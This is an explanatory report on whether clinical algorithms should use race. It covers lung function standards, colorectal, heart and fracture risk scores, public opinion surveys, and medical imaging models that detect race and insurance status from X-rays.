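The flawed standard predicted death far better than the other two, probably because it did not adjust for age. Lung volume falls with age, so a low score mostly identified old people, who are more likely to die. A healthy 85-year-old woman who exhales 1.6 litres would score lower than a 25-year-old man whose asthma has reduced his volume to 2.5 litres. That ranking helps to predict death but is no use for finding lung disease. The flawed standard had no advantage in predicting wheezing, which depends more on the state of the lungs.

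GLI-Global's smaller lead over GLI-2012 in predicting death could arise in the same way. Black Americans die younger on average for many reasons, and leaving race out of the standard lets the score reflect some of that difference. Better prediction of death is therefore weak evidence that a standard describes healthy lungs. The same doubt applies to newer measures that avoid reference equations, such as FEV1Q, which divides FEV1 by a fixed low volume for each sex. Bhakta and colleagues report that FEV1Q predicts death better than standard scores, but it doesn't adjust for age either.

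Vyas and colleagues used a more relevant outcome, how fast patients later lost lung function. Under GLI-Global, 19% of 988 Black patients moved from normal to abnormal on FEV1 or FVC, and 15% of white patients moved from abnormal to normal. Black patients whose FEV1 result became abnormal lost 2.1% of their FEV1 a year, compared with 1.6% for those who were normal under both standards and 1.9% for those who were abnormal under both. White patients whose result became normal lost 1.8% a year, similar to the 2.0% for those who were normal under both.

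The researchers conclude that the new classifications are accurate. The FEV1 figures offer some support for this, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and only 110 Black patients were in the group whose FEV1 classification changed. For FVC, Black patients whose result became abnormal declined no faster than those whose result stayed normal. The study does not establish whether the newly abnormal results represent missed disease or false alarms.

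### Who gains and who loses

A research team used national survey data from 2007 to 2012 to project what would happen if the United States switched completely from GLI-2012 to GLI-Global. About 12.5 million people could gain or lose a finding of impaired breathing. The table shows the net changes for Black and white people.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Low lung volume without blocked airways | +2.34 million | −5.37 million |
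| Moderate or severe chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | +428,000 | −1.10 million |
| Moderate or severe impairment rating for workers | +638,000 | −938,000 |
| Lung function too low for firefighting | +754,000 | −1.27 million |
| Disability pay for veterans, per year | +$1.10 billion | −$0.52 billion |

A much larger share of Black people are affected. Findings of low lung volume without blocked airways would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people. These findings would also fall among Hispanic people, whom GLI-2012 had compared with the white standard.

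The same team found that the two standards predicted symptoms, hospital stays, new disease and death about equally well. The changes in the table can still be large because an AUC-type measure averages over every possible threshold, while a diagnosis or a payment depends on one. At the usual threshold for an abnormal result, GLI-Global had higher sensitivity and lower specificity for most outcomes in Black people, and the reverse in white and Hispanic people.

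The firefighting estimate used a rule under which an applicant with a history of asthma needed at least 90% of the predicted value to pass. The Black woman who blows 2.7 litres would pass with 90% under GLI-2012 but fail with 82% under GLI-Global. A white woman of the same age and height who blows 3.0 litres would go from failing with 86% to passing with 91%. The totals cover adults who have worked around dust or fumes, most of whom will never apply to be firefighters. NFPA 1580, which has revised fitness criteria, has replaced the rule, according to the firefighters' union IAFF (2026).

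A lower score helps people seeking compensation. A Black veteran with the same predicted volumes who blows 2.5 litres would see their score fall from 83% to 76%. If military service caused the lung condition, that score would qualify them for the smallest disability payment, $1,991 a year. About 216,000 Black veterans could receive more, and about 150,000 white veterans could receive less.

These payments have not all followed the doctors' recommendation. *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs and two federal workplace agencies still required race-based equations in some programmes. Most states rely on the American Medical Association's guides to rate injured workers. The association's panel agreed in July 2024 to adopt GLI-Global, but a year later the guides did not yet include it.

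The effect on surgery is harder to classify as a gain or a loss, because refusing to operate could deny some patients a cure but spare others a fatal complication. Surgeons avoid removing part of a lung from patients who might not have enough left to breathe. A specialist named Ramsey told HCPLive (2026) that, in an experiment with a hypothetical patient, surgeons were less willing to operate on lung cancer when they saw race-neutral values. Ramsey added that patients with such poor lung function might have done worse after surgery, but that nobody knows.

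Bhakta and colleagues give the example of a 60-year-old man who needs the upper part of his right lung removed. His expected FEV1 after the operation is 31% of predicted under the Black standard and 28% under one averaged across racial groups. Below 30%, guidelines call for an exercise test before surgery. If surgeons follow the guidelines, the new standard should therefore lead to a further test rather than a refusal to operate.

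### Choosing a standard by its use

The argument for using GLI-Global in diagnosis is that missing a disease usually does more harm than an extra test. With it, Black patients near the threshold are more likely to get a scan or an earlier transplant referral. *Race-Specific and Race-Neutral Equations for Lung Function and Asthma Diagnosis* raises a similar concern about missed asthma in Black children. The main harms of GLI-Global are anxiety and unneeded tests for some Black patients and missed disease in some white patients. Doctors can limit these harms by treating results near the threshold as uncertain and looking at symptoms and earlier tests. Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite a survey of 66 American lung specialists in which 64% preferred race-averaged equations and 9% preferred race-specific ones.

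The case for using GLI-2012 in hiring is that equally healthy applicants of each race pass at about the same rate, which was the purpose of the cotton dust rule. Those similar pass rates are a good reason to keep a race-specific standard if Black workers' smaller average lung volumes do not put them at greater risk on the job. Bhakta and colleagues say there are no data to settle whether they do.

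Some evidence supports holding everyone to the same lung capacity in litres. According to Khazanchi and colleagues, Rossiter and Weill's 1974 study of 244 asbestos workers found no racial difference in the breathing capacity a man needed to reach a given level of exercise. But they also report that estimates of exercise capacity from FEV1 could differ from direct measurements by as much as 150%. If FEV1 is such a poor guide to fitness for a job, an employer would do better to test applicants on the job's tasks than to choose between two lung standards.

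For compensation, the right comparison depends on what the payment is for. If a programme pays people because they cannot work, the cause of their weak lungs doesn't matter. The Social Security Administration already uses a single standard for all racial groups. A worker who sues over asbestos, however, has to show how much harm the asbestos caused, which requires an estimate of how well that worker would have breathed without it. In theory, a race-specific standard could help separate that harm from harm the worker's racial group had already suffered.

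Race-specific lung function standards have helped employers avoid paying compensation. In the 1990s the manufacturer Owens Corning argued that Black workers in Baltimore could not join an asbestos lawsuit because they did not meet race-specific criteria for impairment. Under that argument, a Black worker and a white worker with the same asbestos exposure and lung volume would have had different rights to sue. A Maryland judge rejected the argument in 1999.

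Participants in the society's workshop considered using different equations for different purposes, but many feared this would be too complex and open to bias. The same worker could be healthy enough to hire under one equation but ill enough to compensate under another.

Comparing people with their own earlier results would avoid much of this conflict. An employer could test new workers before they were exposed to dust and watch for an unusually fast decline. Bhakta and colleagues also discuss testing everyone between the ages of 20 and 25, when lungs are near their largest, though they note the cost and that laboratories would profit from the extra tests. A baseline at that age would not reveal any harm done in childhood, and it would come too late for the older patients who are most likely to need a lung test now.

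## Cancer and heart risk scores with and without race

Cancer and heart risk scores predict whether a person will get cancer or have a heart attack, whereas the kidney and lung formulas estimate how well an organ works today. Doctors use the risk scores to decide who should take a preventive drug or have a scan. Leaving race out of these scores often makes them less accurate for minority groups. This usually does little harm when patients are free to choose a treatment, because few decisions change and most of those are close calls. The harm is greater when treatment is scarce or when groups have very different risks.

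### Predicting whether bowel cancer will return

After surgery for colorectal cancer, doctors use regular tests and visits to check whether the cancer has come back. A good prediction would let them follow high-risk patients closely and spare the others. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, tested four ways of handling race in such a model. They used the records of 4,230 patients of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large insurer and hospital group, who had surgery between 2008 and 2013. Within three years the cancer had returned in 9.5% of white, 12.5% of Asian, 13.0% of Hispanic and 13.8% of Black patients. (The Asian group includes Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders.)

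All the models used the same clinical predictors, such as age, cancer stage and the number of lymph nodes examined. One model left out race. A second included race and let its effect vary with cancer stage. A third included interactions that let the effect of every predictor vary with race. The researchers also trained a separate model on each racial group.

The model without race was well calibrated overall but not for Black patients, whose calibration slope was 1.51 (the ideal is 1). A slope above 1 means actual risks vary more than predicted ones, so the model overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk Black patients. Including race lowered the slope to 1.09.

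To compare error rates, the researchers set the threshold for closer follow-up at a predicted risk of 5%. They chose a low threshold because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unneeded test. The table shows the share of recurrences each model missed and the share of patients without a recurrence whom it flagged.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
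| Missed, with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| Missed, with interactions | 8.1% | 8.5% | 10.2% | 7.6% |
| Missed, separate models | 8.4% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 9.5% |
| False alarms, without race | 69% | 65% | 70% | 64% |
| False alarms, with race | 64% | 75% | 76% | 82% |
| False alarms, with interactions | 64% | 65% | 83% | 71% |
| False alarms, separate models | 62% | 69% | 86% | 71% |

Including race raised the scores of minority patients and lowered those of white patients. Applied to the number of recurrences in each group, these rates mean that the model without race missed about 7 recurrences among white patients and 27 among minority patients, while the model with race missed about 17 in each group. The total was the same, but without race most of the missed recurrences were among minority patients. Including race also led to about 100 fewer false alarms for white patients and 170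 more for minority patients.

### How strong the case for including race is

Khor and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that including race made the model fairer on several measures. Including race tripled the gap in false-alarm rates between the best-off and worst-off groups, from 5.6 to 17.8 points. The gap in AUC narrowed mainly because the model became worse at ranking Black patients, whose AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.76. The gap in missed recurrences shrank only from 8.9 to 7.6 points, well within the margin of error.

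The researchers also combined the two kinds of error into one figure called net benefit. A threshold of 5% implies that missing one recurrence is as bad as 19 false alarms (95 divided by 5). By this measure, Black and white patients did slightly better without race in the model, and Hispanic and Asian patients did slightly better with it. Hispanic patients would have done better still if doctors had ignored all four models and followed everyone closely. Among Hispanic patients whom the model without race scored below 5%, the cancer returned in 6.4%, compared with 1.2% of white patients with such scores. Including race reduced the Hispanic figure only to 6.1%.

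These results are partly due to small samples. Only about 60 of the 490 Asian patients had a recurrence within three years, so the drop in their missed recurrences from 10.0% to 1.6% is a change from about six patients to one. The separate models and the model with interactions had to estimate every predictor's effect from groups of this size, and in every group both had a lower AUC than the model without race. Khor and colleagues think larger samples might show a benefit from such models.

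The recurrence labels could also be wrong, because the researchers inferred them from diagnosis codes and patterns of care, and they do not know whether errors in this method differ by race. All the patients had insurance with the same organisation, which should reduce differences in access to care but makes the results less representative of the country.

In studies of other cancers, leaving out race also changed who was flagged. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* found that a model with race was better calibrated in every group. That model correctly flagged more of the Black and Hispanic women who went on to develop advanced cancer, but fewer of the Asian and white women who did. In *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer*, removing race from a model of the years of life gained by screening made far fewer African Americans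 eligible for a scan. An alternative rule, called counterfactual eligibility, made more African Americans eligible without excluding anyone who already qualified.

### Averaging race out of a risk

A less accurate score harms patients only if it leads to worse decisions. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) measured how often that would happen for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. It took race-aware scores that doctors already used and converted each into a race-unaware score.

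To do this, they calculated a person's risk several times, changing only the race. They then averaged the results, weighting each race by its share of people with the same other risk factors. Suppose the race-aware score for a 55-year-old woman with certain blood pressure and cholesterol readings is 9% if she is Black and 6% if she is white. If 30% of the women with these readings are Black and 70% are white, the race-unaware risk for all of them is:

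0.30 × 9% + 0.70 × 6% = 6.9%

Doctors in the study's example recommend a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, when the ten-year risk of heart disease is at least 7.5%. The Black woman gets this recommendation only with the race-aware score, and the white woman does not get it with either score. If the shares were 60% and 40%, the average would be 7.8%, and doctors using the race-unaware score would mistakenly recommend a statin to the white woman.

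Coots and colleagues then asked how much the Black woman loses. In principle, 7.5% is the risk at which the benefits of a statin exactly match its costs and side effects, so someone at 7.5% loses nothing by going without. The value of treatment to anyone else is the difference between their risk and the threshold:

value of treatment = risk − threshold

Net benefit is measured in units of the benefit from treating one person who would otherwise get heart disease. Of 1,000 women with a 9% risk, 90 would get it. The downsides of treating all 1,000 cancel out the benefit to 75 of them, leaving a net benefit of 15. For 1,000 women with a 30% risk, the net benefit would be 225, but averaging over race could not plausibly lower their score below 7.5%, so they would still be treated. The people who lose treatment are mostly those who would have gained little from it.

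### How many decisions changed

The table shows the results for each disease, with benefits in the same unit per 10,000 people.

| | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Statin | Preventive drug | CT scan |
| Risk threshold | 7.5% | 1.67% | 2.0% |
| Same decision with and without race | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Benefit of the race-unaware score | 388 | 11 | 158 |
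| Extra benefit from including race | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |

Including race increased the benefit of the risk scores by about 0.5% for heart disease, 1% for lung cancer and 4% for breast cancer. The gains were larger in minority groups, because an average over all races is closest to the risk of the largest group. Black people gained most for heart disease, Asian people for breast cancer and Hispanic people for lung cancer, but no group gained more than 17 per 10,000. An earlier version of the analysis, *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023), estimated the gain from using race at about $1.50 a person if a screening test costs $100.

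In a population of 100 million, a gain of 2 per 10,000 people is equivalent to treating, at no cost, 20,000 more people who would otherwise have developed heart disease.

The result also depends on how many people have scores near the threshold. In the bowel cancer study, many patients had scores close to the 5% threshold, and including race changed the recommendation for at least 16% of Asian patients. The loss is also small only if the threshold is set at the risk where treatment becomes worthwhile. If statins became worth taking at a risk of 4%, the woman with a risk of 9% would lose more than three times as much.

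Coots and colleagues assumed that the race-aware scores were correct and that treatment equally helps everyone who needs it. They warn that their conclusion may not hold if groups respond differently to treatment or if label bias produces the apparent difference in risk. With label bias, using race could make the errors worse.

### When treatment is scarce

When there is not enough treatment for everyone who would benefit, the threshold for treatment depends on supply and can be far above the point where benefits equal costs, so close calls are rarer.

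Suppose there are only enough statins for people with a risk above 12%. A Black man has a risk of 15%, but averaging over race gives him a score of 11%, so he doesn't get statins. His loss is 15% − 7.5% = 7.5%, or 75 per 1,000 people like him, five times the loss of the woman in the earlier example.

With a 12% threshold for heart disease, Coots and colleagues found that including race would increase the benefit for Black people by about 80 per 10,000, or 15%, over the 533 from the race-unaware score. Some treatment would shift to Black patients from white, Hispanic and Asian patients at lower risk. Statins are not scarce in the United States, but places in care programmes and donor organs are, and many states used race-aware rules to allocate scarce drugs during the COVID-19 pandemic. A hospital that rations treatment by predicted risk therefore has more reason to test the effect of removing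 race than a doctor who uses the score to start a conversation.

### The PREVENT heart equations

The heart score in this analysis came from the pooled cohort equations of 2013, which have separate versions for Black and white people. In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced a replacement called PREVENT, which leaves out race. It predicts heart attacks, strokes and heart failure from age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure, kidney function, diabetes, smoking and current medicines. *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* lists long-term blood sugar, protein in the urine and a deprivation index as further predictors in an expanded version.

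PREVENT's developers built the equations with data on 3.3 million Americans and tested them on another 3.3 million, according to *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations in Primary Prevention*. The equations predict risk over 10 or 30 years, although follow-up averaged only 4.8 years. About 80% of the participants were white.

PREVENT's predictions are much lower than those of the old equations. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* compared the two in a primary care population. The average predicted ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke fell from 7.5% to 3.6%, and the number of patients eligible for statins fell by 70%. Earlier studies had found falls of 49% to 75%.

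Average scores fell most for older, male and Black patients, while eligibility fell by the largest share among younger, female and Black patients. The groups differ because eligibility depends on whether a score reaches a threshold. If a new equation halves every score, an older man's might fall from 20% to 10% and still qualify him, while a younger woman's smaller drop, from 10% to 5%, could make her ineligible.

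This does not show that removing race harmed Black patients. PREVENT also uses newer data, and the old equations generally overestimated risk, so many patients may have been taking statins for little benefit. To isolate the effect of removing race, researchers would have to compare versions of PREVENT with and without it. They should also check whether Black patients with a score of 5% have heart attacks and strokes at that rate. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* offers some reassurance on this point. It describes a test on more than 361,000 patients, a third of them Asian or Hispanic, in which the equations were well calibrated across racial and ethnic groups.

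Coots and colleagues treated the old heart score as correct, but PREVENT's estimates are roughly half as high. For many patients, the outdated score probably caused more error than the choice to include or omit race.

### A deprivation index in place of race

PREVENT's developers left out race partly because including it might lead people to think that racial differences in heart disease are genetic. The deprivation index is meant to capture some of the social causes directly. It is a single score for the disadvantage of a patient's ZIP code, and doctors can leave it out.

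Doctors in Scotland already use a heart risk calculator, ASSIGN, that includes deprivation, but the main calculator for the rest of Europe does not, according to *Use of social deprivation status in primary prevention cardiovascular risk scores*. The paper argues that because poorer people have more heart disease, a score that ignores deprivation may widen the gap in treatment.

Like other area data, a deprivation index describes a patient's neighbours as much as the patient. *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* notes that developers built the version of PREVENT that includes the index on the smaller set of participants for whom they had it. In the statin study, using this version lowered the average score further.

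One recent heart model includes race for this reason. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* cites the ecological fallacy as an argument against relying on area data. In that study, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of white patients had a heart attack, stroke or similar event within three years. The researchers estimate that leaving out race would make the prediction for a typical Black patient about 3 points too low. The gap in event rates was 15 points, so the other predictors must have accounted for most of it.

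Individual social data may do better than an area index. MDedge's *No Impact of Race on Cardiovascular Risk Calculations* reports that researchers removed race from the old heart risk equations and added social factors, using data on 11,638 people, and patients' risk scores did not change. This suggests that other variables can replace race in a heart risk score, but it does not show that a ZIP code is enough.

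### Why surgeons and bone specialists kept race

Two medical societies have refused to remove race from their calculators, one for chest surgery and one for fractures. According to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, the societies argued that removing it would reduce accuracy most for underserved groups.

The Society of Thoracic Surgeons (STS) publishes calculators that estimate the risk of death and complications after heart and chest operations. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, an influential 2020 article by Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, questioned whether such tools should use race. One worry is that a higher estimate for Black patients could discourage surgeons from operating on them. In a reply to a congressional committee, STS wrote that it knew of no objective evidence that its models worsen inequities, and that the article misdescribed how surgeons use them. The lack of such evidence does not show that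 the models are safe, but an estimate that is too low is also dangerous, because the patient may agree to an operation without knowing the real risk.

The use of race in predicting fractures is also disputed. FRAX, a calculator that doctors use in many countries, estimates a person's ten-year risk of breaking a bone because of osteoporosis, or weak bones. The US version multiplies the risk for a white woman with the same risk factors by 0.43 if the patient is Black, 0.50 if she is Asian and 0.53 if she is Hispanic.

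A task force of the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research recommended removing the race adjustments from FRAX. In *The American Society for Bone and Mineral Research Task Force*, the task force accepts that fracture rates differ but finds too little data on how well FRAX works in diverse groups. The International Osteoporosis Foundation disagreed, and *Race-specific FRAX models are evidence-based and support equitable care* (Kanis, Harvey and colleagues, 2024) sets out its case for keeping race.

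US guidelines recommend drugs for many women with thinning bones when their ten-year risk is above 20%. Suppose a white woman has a risk of 24%. A Black woman with the same risk factors has a risk of 24% × 0.43, or about 10%. If 15% of women like them are Black and the rest are white, the race-unaware risk is 22%, so both women would get drugs. The Black woman would take them at half the risk that justifies treatment. The statin example was a close call, but here the two groups' risks are much further apart. The drugs can also cause harm, including an unusual thigh bone fracture that is rare but more common in Asian patients.

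Calibration provides the best support for the adjustment. Kanis and colleagues report that the number of hip fractures was mostly 80% to 90% of what FRAX predicted, with similar ratios across racial groups. They also report that FRAX ranks risk about equally well among Black and white patients, but this is weaker evidence because multiplying everyone's risk in a group by the same number does not change their order. Label bias is probably a smaller problem here than in many other models, since nearly everyone who breaks a hip goes to hospital.

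The multiplier is still not a biological constant, because Black Americans have a much higher risk of fracture than Black people in Africa, as Kanis and colleagues point out. They argue that a predictor must be consistently associated with the outcome but need not cause it. They compare race with patients' self-reported alcohol intake, which is useful even though many people understate how much they drink.

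Kanis and colleagues think the unfairness comes instead from another US rule, under which doctors recommend drugs to any woman past menopause whose bone density is at least 2.5 standard deviations below that of a healthy young adult. At that cutoff, a typical white woman of 65 has an 18% risk of a major fracture, and a typical Black woman of the same age has a 7.5% risk. The white woman would reach a 20% risk at 2.8 standard deviations below the young adult level, and the Black woman at 4.2.

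Many Black women never get a bone density test. The American society's press release (ASBMR) cites research in which Black women were six times less likely than white women to be referred for one. Black and Hispanic women who broke a hip were also less likely to have had the test beforehand. Removing race from FRAX might lead to more referrals if doctors use the score to decide whom to test. But it would overstate these women's risk, and it would not help a woman whose doctor never calculates a score. Kanis and colleagues say that FRAX's developers would reluctantly drop race if the other main US societies asked them to.

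### Arguments for and against using race

In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), the economist Charles Manski makes a general case for including race in risk assessments. A doctor who knows a patient's risk given race and everything else can always choose to ignore race, so the added information cannot lead to a worse choice for the patient. Leaving race out does harm whenever including it would have changed the best decision, as for the woman with a 9% risk of heart disease.

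Critics commonly object that race is a social category, not a biological one, but Manski sees no reason why a social category should not help predict disease. Others want a plausible causal mechanism before doctors use race, and he answers that prediction does not require one. In *What is the general Welfare* (2025), he adds that nobody knows how much accuracy patients would give up to reduce racial disparities.

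The argument is sound if the risks are correct, but doctors have only estimates. In the bowel cancer study, including race slightly reduced the net benefit for Black patients, probably because the training data included too few of them. The argument also depends on the label measuring what matters to the patient, and labels such as visits and spending often do not.

Errors in the other predictors can be a reason to include race. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examined the use of family history to predict colorectal cancer. If a Black man's father had the disease but no doctor diagnosed it, the man will report no family history. A race-unaware model will then lower his predicted risk as much as it would for a man who gives the same answer but whose parents had regular check-ups. A race-aware model can learn to give the answer less weight in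 the group where it is less informative.

Race adjustment can also lower the estimated risk for a group with worse outcomes. Kumar and Rose describe a score, still in use, that estimates the risk of dying in hospital from heart failure. Its developers used data on about 40,000 patients from 2005 to 2007. If two patients differ only in race, the Black patient gets a lower estimated risk. Yet Black Americans have the highest death rate from heart failure of any group. Both can be true if, for example, Black patients more often enter hospital with milder episodes and die later at home. A doctor who used the score to decide which patients need close attention might then pay less attention to Black patients.

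The health economist Basu accepts race in algorithms for some uses and not others, according to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist. Basu's view depends on whether the algorithm detects a current illness or predicts a future outcome, and on whether people use it to find problems or to reward performance. Suppose Medicare pays surgeons more when fewer of their patients die than a model predicts. If Black patients die more often because some hospitals treat them worse, a model that includes race will predict those deaths, and the surgeons there will lose no money. The same model could still help a patient understand the risk of an operation.

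Other objections concern effects outside the individual decision. A race field in a calculator may encourage doctors and patients to think of race as biological, or stigmatise people who already face discrimination. Nobody has measured these harms in the same unit as the benefits, but the results of Coots and colleagues suggest how large they would need to be. Even a modest harm could outweigh a gain of 2 per 10,000 for a statin decision, while the case for leaving out race would have to be much stronger for a rationed treatment or for fracture drugs.

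### What the public thinks

Surveys have begun to answer Manski's question about what patients want. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report a survey by Diao and colleagues of a nationally representative sample of 1,750 US adults. About 80% preferred their doctor to use all available information, including race, and 20% preferred to exclude race. The phrase "all available information" may have made the first answer more attractive.

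*Multinational Public Opinion on Race, Ethnicity, and Algorithmic Reform in Medicine* describes an online survey of 994 adults in 43 countries in January 2026. The researchers recruited similar numbers from ten racial and ethnic groups. About 75% of respondents were comfortable with a cancer risk calculator that used race or ethnicity, compared with 47% for one that used their postcode. If a clinician explained why the calculator used race, 88% were comfortable. Only 13% thought that doctors should never use race or ethnicity in clinical decisions.

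For the lung, kidney and heart calculators, 40% to 48% of respondents preferred the version with race and 17% to 28% preferred the version without it. Results were similar among those who said they had experienced racism in health care. The respondents were volunteers with a median age of 32, so they may not be typical of patients, and probably few were facing the decisions these calculators inform. Still, the survey does not support the idea that patients would find an area deprivation index more acceptable than race.

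Respondents were less satisfied with the racial categories themselves. The share who said the available categories did not represent them well was 22% for the fracture calculator and 43% for the heart calculators. The US version of FRAX has no category for people of mixed race, so a woman with one Black and one white parent has to choose between two results, one of which is less than half the other.

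## Images and clinical notes in models with no race field

Developers can remove race from a heart or cancer risk score by deleting a single field. A model that reads X-rays or doctors' notes may have no such field, but they still contain information about race and insurance. Researchers have trained models to recognise a patient's recorded race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists cannot do. Models trained to find disease may make little use of this information, but their error rates still differ by race. In a 2025 test, one lung cancer model found a much smaller share of cancers in Black participants than in white ones, and the clinical differences that researchers checked did not explain the gap.

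### Recognising race in an X-ray

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from the pixels of medical images. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The networks stayed accurate when trained on chest X-rays from one hospital and tested on those from another.

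The researchers then tested whether factors such as body size or disease could explain the result. They measured how well each one predicted race without the image.

| Information given to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | above 0.95 |
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body size together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

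Even combined, these factors predicted race far less accurately than the images did. The networks also recognised race in X-rays that showed no disease. When the researchers dimmed the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density, the AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95.

Damaging the images did not help locate the information either. An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), divided each X-ray into nine squares. Removing any one square barely changed the result, and a single square from the top row gave an AUC of 0.87 or 0.88 on its own. The networks also recognised race in images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

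Many features that each predict race weakly can together predict it strongly. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are Black and half are white, and each of six unrelated features appears in 60% of Black patients and 40% of white patients. Finding one feature raises the chance that a patient is Black from 50% to 60%, and finding all six raises it to 92%. An X-ray has thousands of pixels, so it could contain many such features.

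Later studies identified some of the cues that let models predict race from medical images. According to Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Lotter found that the position in which staff take the X-ray contributes a lot. Burns and colleagues could predict race from the number of pixels of each shade of grey alone. Race is harder to recognise in some kinds of image than in others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes models that predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos but predicted race poorly. Their race predictions apparently relied on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

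Other medical data contain similar clues. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) predicted race or ethnicity from vital signs alone in *Bias in vital signs?*. Even the number of laboratory tests in a record can be a clue to race, because doctors order tests at different rates for different racial groups.

### Whether diagnostic models use race

A network trained to find pneumonia might also learn to recognise race, which could then influence its diagnoses. To test whether a network trained to find disease learns race, Banerjee and colleagues trained one and then removed its final layer, which turns the features extracted from an image into a diagnosis. They left the rest of the network unchanged and trained a new final layer to predict race from the same features. The new layer predicted race with an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for white patients and 0.80 for Asian patients.

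This test shows that the features contain information about race, but not that the original final layer used it. A network may extract a thousand features and base its diagnosis on only some of them. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to tell whether a model uses the information about race in its features. Sutariya and Petersen report that disease models contained about as much information about race as a network trained on ordinary photographs. If the disease models had learned to rely on race, they would probably contain more.

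Newer networks give a similar result. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), features from a network trained on chest X-rays predicted race with an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.76 for features from a general-purpose network. Much of the information about race therefore seems to be present in any detailed description of the image.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters that image models pick up information about race. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found information about race, age and sex in models for X-rays, eye images and skin images, and argues that it leads to unequal performance. A 2021 study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that X-ray models wrongly labeled sick patients as healthy more often if they were Black, Hispanic, female, young or on Medicaid. Sutariya and Petersen note that the racial differences tend to disappear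 after researchers account for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

Removing information about race from the images is difficult. Banerjee and colleagues could remove it only by degrading the X-rays so much that they expected diagnosis to suffer too. Sutariya and Petersen tried the milder step of cropping each X-ray to the lungs. At a hospital that had not supplied the training data, the AUC for race fell from 0.62 to 0.59, while the AUC for disease barely changed. At the hospital that had supplied the training data, cropping did not reduce the AUC for race.

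### Different errors at the same threshold

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 models for detecting 13 findings, such as pneumonia and fractures, on X-rays from two American hospitals that record race. No model's AUC differed significantly between racial groups at either hospital. But with one threshold for all patients, the false-positive rate differed significantly between groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The typical gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 percentage points at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

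Both results can be true because AUC depends only on the order of patients within a group. If a model gave every white patient 5 extra points, it would still rank white patients in the same order, but more of them would pass the threshold. The model would then find more of the disease in white patients and raise more false alarms among them. The results for patients under 40 at the first hospital follow this pattern.

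| Patients under 40 | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|
| Findings detected | 50% | 70% |
| False alarms | 13% | 28% |

The researchers repeated the experiment with networks pretrained on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group, and with a network with random weights. The typical gap in false alarms was between 9 and 10 points in both cases, the same as for the original models. Balancing the pretraining data therefore did not remove the gap. The gap also did not depend on the network learning to recognise race beforehand, because the random network had learned nothing before the researchers added a final layer to detect disease.

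The study does not identify the cause of the gap. Differences in age and patient position explain only part of it, and it remained significant in 88 of the 117 models after the researchers accounted for both. The study also does not prove that the models rank patients equally well in every group. At the first hospital, AUC typically differed by 0.06 between the best and worst groups, but a difference had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant.

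Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model. Separate thresholds for racial groups could make error rates more similar, but the decision would then depend on the patient's race, even though the model does not take race as an input. Lotter reduced a racial gap in missed disease by setting separate thresholds for different X-ray positions, which does not require knowing a patient's race.

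### Insurance in a normal X-ray

Insurance status can also be predicted from an X-ray, though much less accurately. Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, trained networks to distinguish patients with private insurance from those on Medicare or Medicaid. They used only X-rays with no abnormal findings, from patients under 65. The best AUC was 0.70 at one hospital and 0.68 at the other.

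A model that used only age, race and sex reached an AUC of 0.59, so these factors do not seem to be the main explanation. When the researchers trained a network on white patients alone, the AUC at the first hospital was still 0.70. They suggest that stress, nutrition and access to care may leave faint traces in the body, and that differences in equipment or procedures may also contribute.

The network may be detecting poor health as well as low income, including illness that the X-ray labels do not cover. People under 65 who have Medicare usually qualify because of a disability, and someone whose chest X-ray shows no abnormal finding can still have a serious disease elsewhere in the body.

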